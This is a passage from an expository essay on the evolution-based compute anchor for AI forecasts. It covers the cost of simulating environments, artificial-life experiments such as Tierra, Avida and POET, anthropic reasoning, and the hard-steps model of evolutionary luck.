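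Language models learn from human-written text, which contains much of what evolved brains and human cultures had already worked out. The 5 × 10^26 FLOP excludes both the evolution of those brains and the thinking behind the text, so the 50 seconds should not be read as the amount of evolution's computation needed to produce intelligence from scratch. An evolutionary algorithm that started with random networks and no human data would lack that knowledge, and the success of language models is very little evidence of how much computation it would need.

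## Whether the environment must be simulated too

Estimates based on counting neurons cover only what happened inside nervous systems. Natural selection also depended on animals' bodies and environment, so anyone who reran evolution on a computer would have to simulate those too. The extra computation could be negligible or could far exceed the rest, depending on how much detail the environment needs.

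### What counting neurons leaves out

The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that neurons fire in response to what an animal senses, so simulating them requires simulating the animal's surroundings too. Sempere compares this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose designers had to simulate the board as well as the neural network. Simulating a planet might take a great deal of computation, unlike simulating a Go board, which takes almost none.

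The omission matters most to people who use the evolution anchor as an upper bound, as Sempere had. He did not know how large the error was, and recommended that readers change their forecasts only slightly.

Jennifer Lin made a similar objection. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, she said a rerun of evolution would need a complex environment that changes as Earth's did, a search space that includes the brain designs evolution explored, and simulated bodies to connect those brains to the environment. Lin thought virtual reality was already good enough that building such an environment would not delay AI, but that running it might take a significant share of the total computation. Her *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) also argues that nobody knows how to specify a space of designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer can search efficiently. A more detailed environment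 would not help if the search space contained no such design.

### What a world might cost

Ahuja and Schmidt turned Sempere's examples into totals by multiplying the peak speed of suitable hardware by 10^16 seconds, the length of evolutionary time that Cotra uses. The table adds two rows calculated the same way, one for a 60-petaFLOPS weather computer that Sempere mentions and one for giving each of Cotra's 10^21 worms its own Minecraft-like world.

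| Environment | FLOP/s | Total FLOP | Relative to Cotra's 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft-like world | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^-14 |
| Earth's atmosphere, on a 2002 supercomputer | 4 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^-12 |
| Earth's atmosphere, on a 60-petaFLOPS computer | 6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^32 | 6 × 10^-9 |
| A Minecraft-like world for every worm | 5 × 10^32 | 5 × 10^48 | 5 × 10^7 |
| Every atom, at one operation a second | 10^44 | 10^60 | 10^19 |

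Simulating a single Minecraft-like world or weather model would add a negligible amount to Cotra's total. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that the figure for the 2002 supercomputer is too high, because it assumes that the machine runs for the whole of evolutionary time. The machine actually simulated a day of weather in about 25 minutes, using 4 × 10^16 FLOP. At that rate, simulating 10^16 seconds of weather would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the same as the Minecraft-like world. But a weather model computes wind, temperature and moisture in blocks of air several kilometres wide, and it doesn't include anything an animal could eat.

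The figure for simulating every atom comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. When a person learns, the brain's own activity improves the brain, so it makes sense to count neural computation. Evolution improves DNA, and an animal's neurons, like its heart and its surroundings, matter only through their effect on its survival and reproduction. Meandering Moose therefore counts atoms: 10^28 per person, times 10^10 people, times 10^6 to allow for other life and the environment. The essay gives the result as 10^70 FLOP, but its own factors multiply to 10^60, the figure Ahuja and Schmidt use.

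As the essay says, one operation per atom per second is a serious underestimate. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, which would raise the total to at least 10^75 operations. The argument is right that natural selection gives neurons no special status, but a simulation doesn't have to track every atom. It only has to get the effects on survival and reproduction roughly right, and a program can calculate the temperature of a pond without following its molecules.

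As the row with a world for every worm shows, the low estimates cover one shared world but omit the computation of what each of 10^21 animals senses and how its body moves. Cotra allows 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm's nervous system, so the environment adds little computation only if it takes well under 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. Even a crude body with 24 segments, updated 100 times a second at 100 operations per segment, would take 2.4 × 10^5 FLOP/s, or 24 times as much as the nervous system. On those assumptions, the total would be a little over 2 × 10^42 FLOP, which is well within the uncertainty of the neuron counts.

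### Cheaper worlds

One reader replied to Sempere that giving the environment 4 × 10^24 FLOP per simulated second would add 40% to Cotra's total, which makes no difference at this level of precision. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each 10 m by 10 m square would get nearly 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly what a good graphics card delivers. That seems enough for detailed physics, and neglecting empty areas could save more computation. Sempere doubted that the world would divide so neatly, because things move between squares and the whole has to stay consistent.

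The budget looks much tighter per animal. An average square would contain 200 million worms, with 4,000 FLOP/s for each. Giving every worm even a modest graphics card of 10^11 FLOP/s would bring the total to 10^48 FLOP. The same reader preferred to provide cards only for the larger animals, because he or she thought the worms didn't matter much. Ten billion creatures of human size could have about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings. The reader may be right about the worms, but their neurons account for almost all of Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, so an estimate that leaves worms out of the environment should also recalculate the computation for neurons.

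Shulman and Bostrom question whether the simulated environment needs to resemble nature at all. AI programs already develop in abstract settings such as theorem provers and game tournaments, and a test of competence could take far fewer operations than simulating a brain for its whole natural life. Cotra's report similarly argues that mathematical environments take very little computation to run and may still be rich enough to train very capable systems. She also notes that programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games do, and expects that environments will continue to need no more computation than the agents in them.

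Shulman and Bostrom also consider letting simulated brains control robots, so that the real world would supply the physics, as it did for evolution, and computers would not have to simulate it. But robots move in real time, so repeating important evolutionary developments could take millions of years.

Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for the simplest world that could produce intelligence. One idea was to simulate only as much detail as the human ancestor with the sharpest senses could perceive, but this leaves out microorganisms, which shaped human evolution without becoming intelligent. They gave up partly because the answer would rest on a guess about what evolution needed, rather than on what it did. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a low upper bound on the computation needed, because nobody has shown that natural selection would produce intelligence in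 a much simpler world.

### What simulated worlds have evolved

Small experiments offer some evidence on how detailed an environment must be for selection to work. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, the organisms are short programs in a shared block of computer memory. Ray wrote the ancestor, an 80-instruction program that copied itself. The system introduced random errors and deleted old or faulty programs when the memory filled up. Tierra has no explicit fitness function, but programs that copy themselves faster become more common.

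Parasites soon appeared. They were too short to copy themselves, so they ran their neighbours' copying code instead. Hosts that were immune to them evolved next, and eventually hyper-parasites did too. Ray (1995), in *hyper-parasites*, describes one that differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite ran its copying code, the code kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. These programs evolved in a world with no physics, where the surroundings that mattered were other programs.

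Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, used a more realistic world in 1994. His creatures were jointed blocks driven by small neural circuits, and a single genome encoded both body and circuit. He scored them on swimming, walking, jumping or following a light, and later had pairs compete for a cube. A run with 300 creatures and 100 generations took about three hours on a parallel supercomputer, and many of the creatures paddled or crawled in ways he had not planned. Sims also found that the creatures evolved to exploit any error in the simulated physics, even rounding errors that created energy from nothing. A world that takes little compute to simulate must therefore be accurate wherever an error could raise a creature's score, and nobody can list all those places in advance.

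Each of Sims's behaviours needed its own fitness function. More than twenty years later, Stanton (2017) wrote in a doctoral thesis on evolved 3D creatures that no earlier work had evolved a sequence of increasingly complex behaviours in a single system. The choice of task still has a large effect on what evolves. MIT's *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems* describes a simulator in which creatures that had to navigate tended to evolve compound eyes like an insect's, while those that had to tell objects apart tended to evolve more camera-like eyes.

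The most informative experiments used Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown built in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. In *Digital Evolution*, Adami calls Tierra a proof of concept. He wanted a system he could experiment on as biologists do with bacteria. Avida added rewards to Tierra's design, so that a program that completes a computing task gets extra processor time and reproduces faster.

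In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded Avida's programs for performing nine logic functions. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and harder ones increased it more, up to a factor of 32 for EQU, the hardest. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The programs have only one logical instruction, NAND, and EQU requires at least five NANDs, coordinated with other instructions. The shortest version the researchers could write by hand was 19 instructions long.

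When simpler functions were also rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues then removed the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, in 36 different combinations, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU, so no particular simpler function was essential. They also tested an all-or-nothing fitness function, like the one in the eight-bit example but applied to programs instead of strings. When only EQU was rewarded, none of 50 populations evolved it, although on average they tried more genotypes than the populations with all the rewards.

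The researchers could also trace every mutation. In one population, EQU appeared 111 steps from the ancestor, in a program that needed 35 of its 60 instructions to perform it, 22 of which also served simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. A complex ability sometimes depends on an earlier harmful mutation, so an engineer who discards every inferior variant to save computation may prevent that ability from evolving.

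Someone still had to set larger rewards for harder functions. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) tested whether other organisms could replace those rewards. They gave no extra reward for harder functions and added parasites, which could infect a host only if the two shared at least one function. A host could escape by switching to a new function, but the parasites could still infect hosts that used earlier functions, so hosts had to move on to harder ones.

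| What selection favoured | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine functions, with larger rewards for harder ones | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and most of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |
| Any function, with no extra reward for harder ones | 0 of 50 |
| The same, with coevolving parasites | 17 of 50 |

When Zaman and colleagues froze the parasites' evolution halfway through a run, or replayed parasites recorded in an earlier run, the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond to them. Avida's physical world takes about as little computation to simulate as a world can, so these results support Shulman and Bostrom's view that realism isn't essential. They also suggest that rivals are an important part of the environment and that a fixed test cannot fully replace them.

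But EQU is very far from intelligence, and the experiments were tiny. One of the 2003 populations had 3,600 programs and ran for 100,000 of Avida's time units. Each program executed about 30 instructions per time unit, for a total of about 10^10 instructions. Even if each instruction needed a thousand machine operations, the run would be 28 orders of magnitude smaller than the evolution anchor.

### Why simulated worlds run out of novelty

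Researchers in artificial life use "open-ended evolution" for a process that keeps producing new kinds of organism or behaviour, often of growing complexity, with no sign of a limit. Life on Earth is the standard example. They disagree about the exact definition, and no finite experiment can prove that novelty would continue forever. A 2024 position paper by Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind defines open-endedness relative to an observer. The system must keep producing things that the observer cannot yet predict, but that become more predictable as the observer studies what came before. Random noise fails this test because it has no pattern to learn.

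Most simulated worlds produce a burst of novelty and then settle into small variations, partly because they offer organisms few different ways to survive and reproduce. After an Avida population has mastered all nine functions, the environment has no harder task to reward. In Tierra, selection favours quick copying, which is usually easier for short programs, and some runs produced replicators of only 22 instructions. A population can drift away from the simplest viable form without pressure towards complexity, but Zaman and colleagues found that this drift was slow and limited.

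The encoding also limits what can evolve. Sims's creatures could vary their blocks and circuits, but could not invent a new material. Living things also create opportunities for one another, as trees do for climbing animals, and most artificial worlds have few such interactions. Existing designs might do better with far larger populations and longer runs, but nobody has tested this at anywhere near a planetary scale. The failures so far are therefore only weak evidence that simple worlds cannot produce intelligence, though they make it risky to assume that more computation alone would be enough.

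### Worlds that change with their inhabitants

POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, evolves the environments as well. It starts with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. The program mutates the terrain by adding gaps, stumps and rough patches, and keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It then uses evolution strategies to train a walker for each course. It also regularly tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker when another does better there.

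These transfers were important. Walkers trained from scratch on POET's hardest courses failed, even when the researchers gave them a series of courses leading directly to the target. POET's walkers had often reached those courses through quite different ones. As in Avida, the useful stepping stones were hard to identify in advance. But the terrain had only a few adjustable features, and POET eventually ran out of substantially new courses. A 2020 version with a richer encoding was still producing new, solvable courses when its runs ended, though all of them were still obstacle courses for a walker.

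Clune has argued that generating environments automatically is one of the main ingredients of "AI-generating algorithms", which would produce general AI with little human design. Language models have since widened the range of environments that a program can generate. In OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor and colleagues presented in 2025, one language model writes the code for new tasks, including the code that scores them, and another judges whether they are interestingly different from earlier ones. The tasks are therefore no longer limited to a fixed list of terrain features. However, the judgement of what is interesting comes from human writing, so the system relies on knowledge that played no part in natural evolution.

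A January 2026 project, Digital Red Queen, returned to Core War, the programming game that inspired Tierra. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues had a language model evolve programs that fight for control of a shared memory, and in each round a new program had to beat all its predecessors. Over many rounds the programs gained general ability, performing better against human-written opponents they had never faced. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a capable program, but separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, which is disappointing for anyone who wants open-ended evolution.

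Another way to get a rich environment is to learn it from data. A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, given what an agent does, so an agent can practise in the predicted environment. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used an evolution strategy to train a small controller entirely inside a learned model of a shooting game, and the controller then succeeded in the real game. At first, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, much as Sims's creatures exploited faulty physics. Making the model's predictions more random largely fixed this.

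World models have since become far more capable. In September 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by practising inside a world model trained on recorded play. The agent learned by gradient descent and never played the actual game during training. The model runs in real time on a single AI chip that can perform about 10^15 operations a second, about 2,000 times what Sempere allows for Minecraft itself. Ten billion such worlds, one for each creature of human size, would need 10^25 operations a second, the same as Cotra's estimate for all the worms.

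Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates explorable worlds from written descriptions, and the company has tested its game-playing agent SIMA 2 in them. This makes varied environments much easier to obtain, but at its release Genie 3 could keep a world consistent for only a few minutes and had trouble modelling several independent agents together. This second limit matters because in Avida, other evolving organisms pushed populations towards harder functions without any reward for difficulty.

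## Whether the evolution of intelligence on Earth was a matter of luck

Both evolutionary arguments for general AI assume that intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution to produce. If that is false, even a faithful simulation of Earth would probably not produce intelligence. In Shulman and Bostrom's "Non-hard Intelligence" scenario, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with an intelligent species. In their "Hard Intelligence" scenario, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

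Whether intelligence evolves easily or only by rare luck, every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, because planets where it didn't have nobody to ask the question. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

### What one can infer from existing

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Shulman and Bostrom work with the two leading approaches:

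- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, which might be "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings".
- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things equal, the fact that you exist should make you favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

In their example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10 if it lands heads, or a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. Nobody can see into the other rooms. You know all this, and then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

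| | Probability of heads before you see your room number | After you learn that it is 10 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, the number of people doesn't affect the starting odds, so heads and tails begin equally likely. Everybody has a low room number if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people do if it landed tails, so learning that your number is low makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under SIA, you first weight each outcome by the number of people you might be, which is ten for heads and a thousand for tails, so tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that your number is low then makes the two equally likely, because ten people have low numbers either way.

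The same reasoning applies if the coin is replaced with the difficulty of evolving intelligence. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all its members find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether this is easy or hard. Under SSA, our own evolution is therefore no evidence about which is true. Traits that intelligent observers did not need in order to exist are still informative. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. If the two hypotheses are that it evolves on 1% and on 100% of comparable planets, finding it on Earth favors the second by a factor of 100.

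SIA, by contrast, makes Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because it would produce about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the odds against Hard Intelligence would still be 10^976 to one. But SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth, and aliens might have settled here first. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not astronomically rare.

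This would practically settle the premise, but many people think no one should reach such a confident conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. SIA also has other awkward consequences. Anyone who gives the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must, after applying SIA, be certain of it. A reader of Shulman and Bostrom replied that the mistake is to assign probabilities to infinity so casually. That may be right, but the update is still enormous for a finite number such as 10^1000. A weakness of SSA is that its answers can depend on the choice of reference class. If the class in the coin example contained only people who know they have low room numbers, the discovery would leave heads and tails equally likely.

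More recently, Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, rejects the selection effect itself. Applied to the origin of life, Carter's argument assigns life on Earth a probability of 1 whether life starts easily or not, because we could not have observed anything else. Whitmire replies that known facts could never support any theory if we always gave them a probability of 1. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) agrees that we should ask how probable the evidence was before it came about. By that standard, Earth's success does favour the view that evolution is easy. But in Shulman and Bostrom's example, it favours that view by a factor of 10^1000, the same as under SIA, so people who find SIA's conclusion too strong have the same reason to distrust this one.

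### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Without SIA, the premise needs evidence that observers aren't guaranteed to find. Because of the selection effect, observers will always find that everything their intelligence required evolved at least once among their own ancestors. Convergent evolution, in which a trait also evolves independently in another lineage, is evidence that the trait is easy to evolve, because the selection effect doesn't guarantee the additional origin.

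The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems, bigger for their body size than those of fish or reptiles, and can remember, signal visually and use tools. Corvids, the family of crows and ravens, separated from our line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

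These cases make it unlikely that the path from a simple nervous system to complex learning and tool use depended on an extraordinary accident. Shulman and Bostrom point out several ways in which luck could still be hiding:

- The animals may be clever in a way that doesn't lead any further. Chess programs beat people at chess, but nobody could turn one into a general AI by extending it.
- All these lineages inherited neurons. As far as Shulman and Bostrom knew in 2012, nervous systems had evolved only once, so the first one could have been arbitrarily improbable.
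- The common ancestor may have had some less visible advantage. Eyes seem to have evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor of the animals with eyes already had.
- Earth itself may be unusually favourable, although a lucky orbit or geology is unlikely to correspond to anything that AI developers would find difficult.

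A shared accident could also have come later. If large-brained land animals could spread only after an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, crows and elephants benefited from the same event as humans. Octopuses are harder to explain this way.

The largest gap in this evidence is between clever animals and people, because no other living species has anything like human abilities. This might mean that the final transition to human intelligence was very improbable, or that the first species to make it stops others from following. Humans have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, with our own species surviving at the expense of the rest. Biologists still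 debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Even if they did, Neanderthals were so closely related to us that we can learn little from them about how hard it is to get from an ape to a human.

### The hard-steps model

The timing of evolution is separate evidence, and it partly counts against the premise. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve is close to the total time the Earth stays habitable. On current figures, evolution took around 4 billion of roughly 5.5 billion habitable years. The Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics and the speed of evolution on biology, so there is no obvious reason for the two to match.

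Carter reasoned that if intelligence typically evolved in far less time than planets stay habitable, we would probably find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically took far longer, nearly all planets would become uninhabitable first, and the few successes would often come fairly late in the habitable period, as ours did. It would be a coincidence if the typical time equaled the time available. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable and is therefore rare.

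To explain the delay, he proposed that evolution has to get through a few "hard steps", each with an expected waiting time longer than the whole period available. The economist Robin Hanson compares such steps to picking locks by trial and error. In a smaller version of his example, a burglar has one hour to open two locks in order, and each lock takes 100 hours on average. The chance of opening both in time is about (1/100)^2 ÷ 2, or one in 20,000. We divide by two because the locks must be opened in order. In the rare successful runs, the two openings happen at roughly random times within the hour. On average, the first lock opens after 20 minutes and the second after 40, which leaves 20 minutes to spare.

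Now suppose that the second lock takes a million hours on average. The chance of success falls to one in 200 million, but the successful runs look the same as before, with openings at 20 and 40 minutes. Someone who hears only about successes cannot tell which lock was harder, or how hard either was.

If n hard steps must be completed within a period of length T, each step takes about T/(n + 1) in successful runs, and about the same amount of time remains at the end. The chance of success is proportional to T^n, so with two hard steps, doubling the time makes success four times as likely. Cancer researchers have used the same model since the 1950s, because a cell usually needs several rare mutations to become cancerous, and their data confirm the power law. The cancer data support the mathematics, but not the claim that the history of life had hard steps.

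Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use the model to estimate n for Earth, taking T as 5.4 billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, and setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to that gives about 3.9 steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which gives 12.5 steps by the same method. They use six as a middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

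The time remaining also rules out a large number of hard steps. If a fifth of the period is left, a planet that eventually completes all n steps has a 0.8^n chance of having done so by now. For seven steps this is 21%, but for a hundred it is about one in five billion. Shulman and Bostrom infer that the evolution of the brain cannot have included hundreds of hard steps masked by the selection effect, and that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. If six earlier hard steps occurred at random times over 4.4 billion years, the chance that any of them occurred in the last six million would be under 1%.

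The model therefore limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a Bayesian analysis of four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. The researchers treat every order of magnitude of expected waiting time for each transition as equally likely, then update on the fossil dates and correct for the selection effect. They find that these transitions would typically take longer than Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. But as the assumed waiting times grow without limit, the probability of the observed dates levels off instead of falling to zero. Beyond that point, the dates can't distinguish very hard transitions from impossibly hard ones, so the estimate depends on the longest waiting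 time the researchers are willing to consider.

### Did evolution have to wait for oxygen?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues said that a model explaining the long delays without rare chance events could overturn their conclusion. Mills and colleagues propose one in their reassessment, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. The usual reason for thinking these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once.

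Something probable might seem to have happened only once for three reasons. First, other instances may have died out without trace. Nearly all photosynthetic algae and plants descend from one ancient merger between a cell and a bacterium, which biologists thought was unique until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had undergone a similar merger about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would recognise their fossils. Second, the first lineage to succeed may fill the available niche and keep competitors out. Third, that lineage may destroy the conditions that made its own origin possible, as life did when it filled the atmosphere with oxygen.

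Mills and colleagues attribute the delays to the environment. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere reached this reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history so far. Measured from then, humans appeared 400 million years into a period of perhaps 1.4 billion years, which is not especially late. They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the rise in oxygen to be a likely event, since otherwise intelligence would still depend on luck, in geology rather than biology. They suggest checking this by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars.

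Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that any single step might have had to wait for the right conditions. But he objects that the gaps between the steps are similar to one another and to the time that life on Earth has left, which looks like a coincidence unless there were hard steps. He also asks why we see no aliens. If intelligence is likely on planets like ours, something must almost always stop civilisations from spreading visibly through space, and Mills and colleagues don't say what.

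The argument from the gaps is weaker than it looks. In the hard-steps model, the gaps should have similar averages, but on any one planet they should vary, with a standard deviation of about 85% of the mean for five steps. Mills and colleagues put the actual gaps at 0.84 billion years on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion, or roughly 25–50% of the mean. The model therefore predicts the right order of magnitude but not such regular spacing. Five events chosen in hindsight are also a small sample. The absence of visible aliens is a better objection, although the obstacle might well lie in space travel or survival rather than in the evolution of intelligence. The question remains open. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) returns to the genetic code and symbolic language as possible bottlenecks, which are close to the two hard steps that Carter first proposed.

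### Turning luck into a multiplier

Ege Erdil, who made the estimate from Earth's energy supply, tried to work out how much luck could add to the computation needed. He posed the problem in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. If evolution succeeds with probability p, the obvious correction is to multiply the computation by 1/p. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil took p from Hanson's middle scenario, in which one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that expands through space. Multiplying by 1/p would then raise Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^61.

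But this assumes that somebody simulates 10^20 separate Earths, each from the beginning and for a fixed period. John Schulman pointed out that one long run is far more useful than many short ones. A long run keeps the steps it has completed, and with n hard steps its chance of success grows as T^n, where T is the length of the run. The run needs to last only about 10^(20/n) times as long to make up for a probability of 10^-20.

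| Hard steps | Multiplier | 10^41 FLOP becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |
| 12 | 50 | 5 × 10^42 |

Ahuja and Schmidt summarise the result as an increase of up to six orders of magnitude, which is roughly what Hanson's range of 3 to 12 steps gives. Hanson's probability is for civilisations that spread through space. If most intelligent species never spread, intelligence is more common than that probability implies, and the multiplier is smaller.

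The calculation also assumes that the steps are about equally hard. If they aren't, the multiplier could be much too low. When both locks in the earlier example take 100 hours, the rule gives a run of √20,000, or about 140 hours, while the real average is 200. If the second lock takes a million hours instead, the rule gives about 14,000 hours, but the burglar would need about a million. One exceptionally hard step can therefore undo most of the advantage of a long run, and we can't tell from the dates in the fossil record whether there was one.

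At the lower end, Erdil argues that no adjustment may be necessary. If everything relevant to general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, and hard steps lie hundreds of millions of years apart, that period was too short to contain one. But the waiting time for a step starts when the previous step is complete, not when the ancestors of humans separated from those of other apes. Half a billion years of animal evolution could have passed before a rare change finally occurred in an ape. The model is therefore compatible with one hard step in the last few million years, though it makes two very unlikely.

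*Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how a lucky step in the evolution of intelligence could go unnoticed. An ordinary part of the brain evolves gradually alongside a crude part that does a difficult job badly. By sheer luck, a much better version of the crude part appears and replaces it, and natural selection keeps improving the rest. This could look like steady progress in the fossil record.

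Only the luck that came after the first neurons matters for a computer rerun that starts with neurons. Most of Mills and colleagues' five candidates came earlier, so including them in the multiplier exaggerates how much luck the rerun needs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* gives one idea of how hard a remaining step might be. The simulated universe that best fits the evidence, under both SSA and SIA, has five hard steps that would each take 75 billion years on average. If one of them came after the first neurons, evolution completed it in about 0.6 billion years. A rerun would typically take 125 times as long, raising 10^41 FLOP to about 10^43.

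Shulman and Bostrom mention another kind of luck that cannot be detected from timing. Perhaps nervous systems evolve easily, but most early designs can never lead to human-level intelligence, and whichever design comes first shuts out the others. Running a simulation stuck with an unsuitable design for longer would not help. But if one design in a thousand is suitable, an engineer who recognised the dead ends early could restart from the first nervous systems and avoid simulating a thousand full histories.

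### What engineers don't have to repeat

Many of the problems that evolution may have needed luck to solve are ones that AI developers have already solved or never had. A computer program doesn't need a genetic code, complex cells or oxygen. Erdil argues that if the origin of life was the lucky step, AI research has already achieved the equivalent, and the rest of evolution may have needed no special luck. Shulman and Bostrom thought it somewhat more plausible that real neurons involve a difficulty that simplified models miss. This is less of a worry than it was in 2012, given what today's AI systems can do with artificial neurons far simpler than real ones.

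The evolution of humans from apes is the most serious remaining candidate for a lucky step, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe how improbable it might have been. On one theory, human language depends on the ability to combine words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases without limit. If this ability required several genetic changes that were useless separately, the right combination could have taken an extremely long time to arise. Other researchers think language improved gradually under natural selection, much as eyes did. Developers of language models don't have to settle the matter, because their models learn language from text that people have written.

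The AI researcher Quintin Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution searched over genomes and each animal then had to learn almost everything from the beginning, whereas developers don't train AI systems by running a vast search over learners that each start from nothing. So even if the search over genomes succeeded only by luck, ordinary AI development doesn't depend on repeating it.

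Luck therefore weakens the argument from evolutionary algorithms much more than it weakens the argument from problem difficulty. An evolutionary run that started with random networks and no human data would have to repeat any hard step that followed the first neurons. On the assumptions above, that might multiply the computation by a hundred or a few thousand, which is no more than the uncertainty already in the 10^41 figure. But for anyone who rejects SIA, the fossil record puts no upper limit on how improbable a single step could have been, so 10^41 FLOP is not a guaranteed upper bound for such a run.

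## How much computation a better search could save

An engineer who wanted to evolve general AI would have no reason to copy natural selection faithfully. Natural selection had no goal, and it got very little information out of each life and death. An engineer can choose what to select for and, with some methods, learn far more from each trial. Saving only a few orders of magnitude from a total such as Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would still leave the evolutionary route infeasible, but saving fifteen might make it feasible.

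### What an engineer need not copy

Shulman and Bostrom list several inefficiencies that they think an engineer could avoid fairly easily:

- Natural selection acts on every trait that affects reproduction. Much of it goes into things like immune systems, which have to keep up with parasites.
- Intelligence is costly. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so cleverer animals do not always leave more offspring. Where most animals die young, learning has little time to pay off.
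- Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and evolution makes no use of the fact that some mutations have similar effects.
- Populations get stuck at local optima, meaning designs that no small change can improve. An engineer could notice this and allow more exploration, or set a smooth series of increasingly difficult tests.

Generations are also slow. Animals take days to decades to grow up, and each one has to learn almost everything from scratch. A program can copy everything a trained network has learned into the network's offspring.

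Avoiding lethal mutations would save little, because the estimates of evolution's computation count the activity of nervous systems, and an embryo with a lethal mutation often dies before it has much of one. Eliminating parasites or harmful mutations could make the search less effective, since both parasites and a harmful mutation helped populations in the Avida experiments evolve harder functions. An engineer who doesn't know how intelligence evolved can't be sure which parts of the process were unnecessary.

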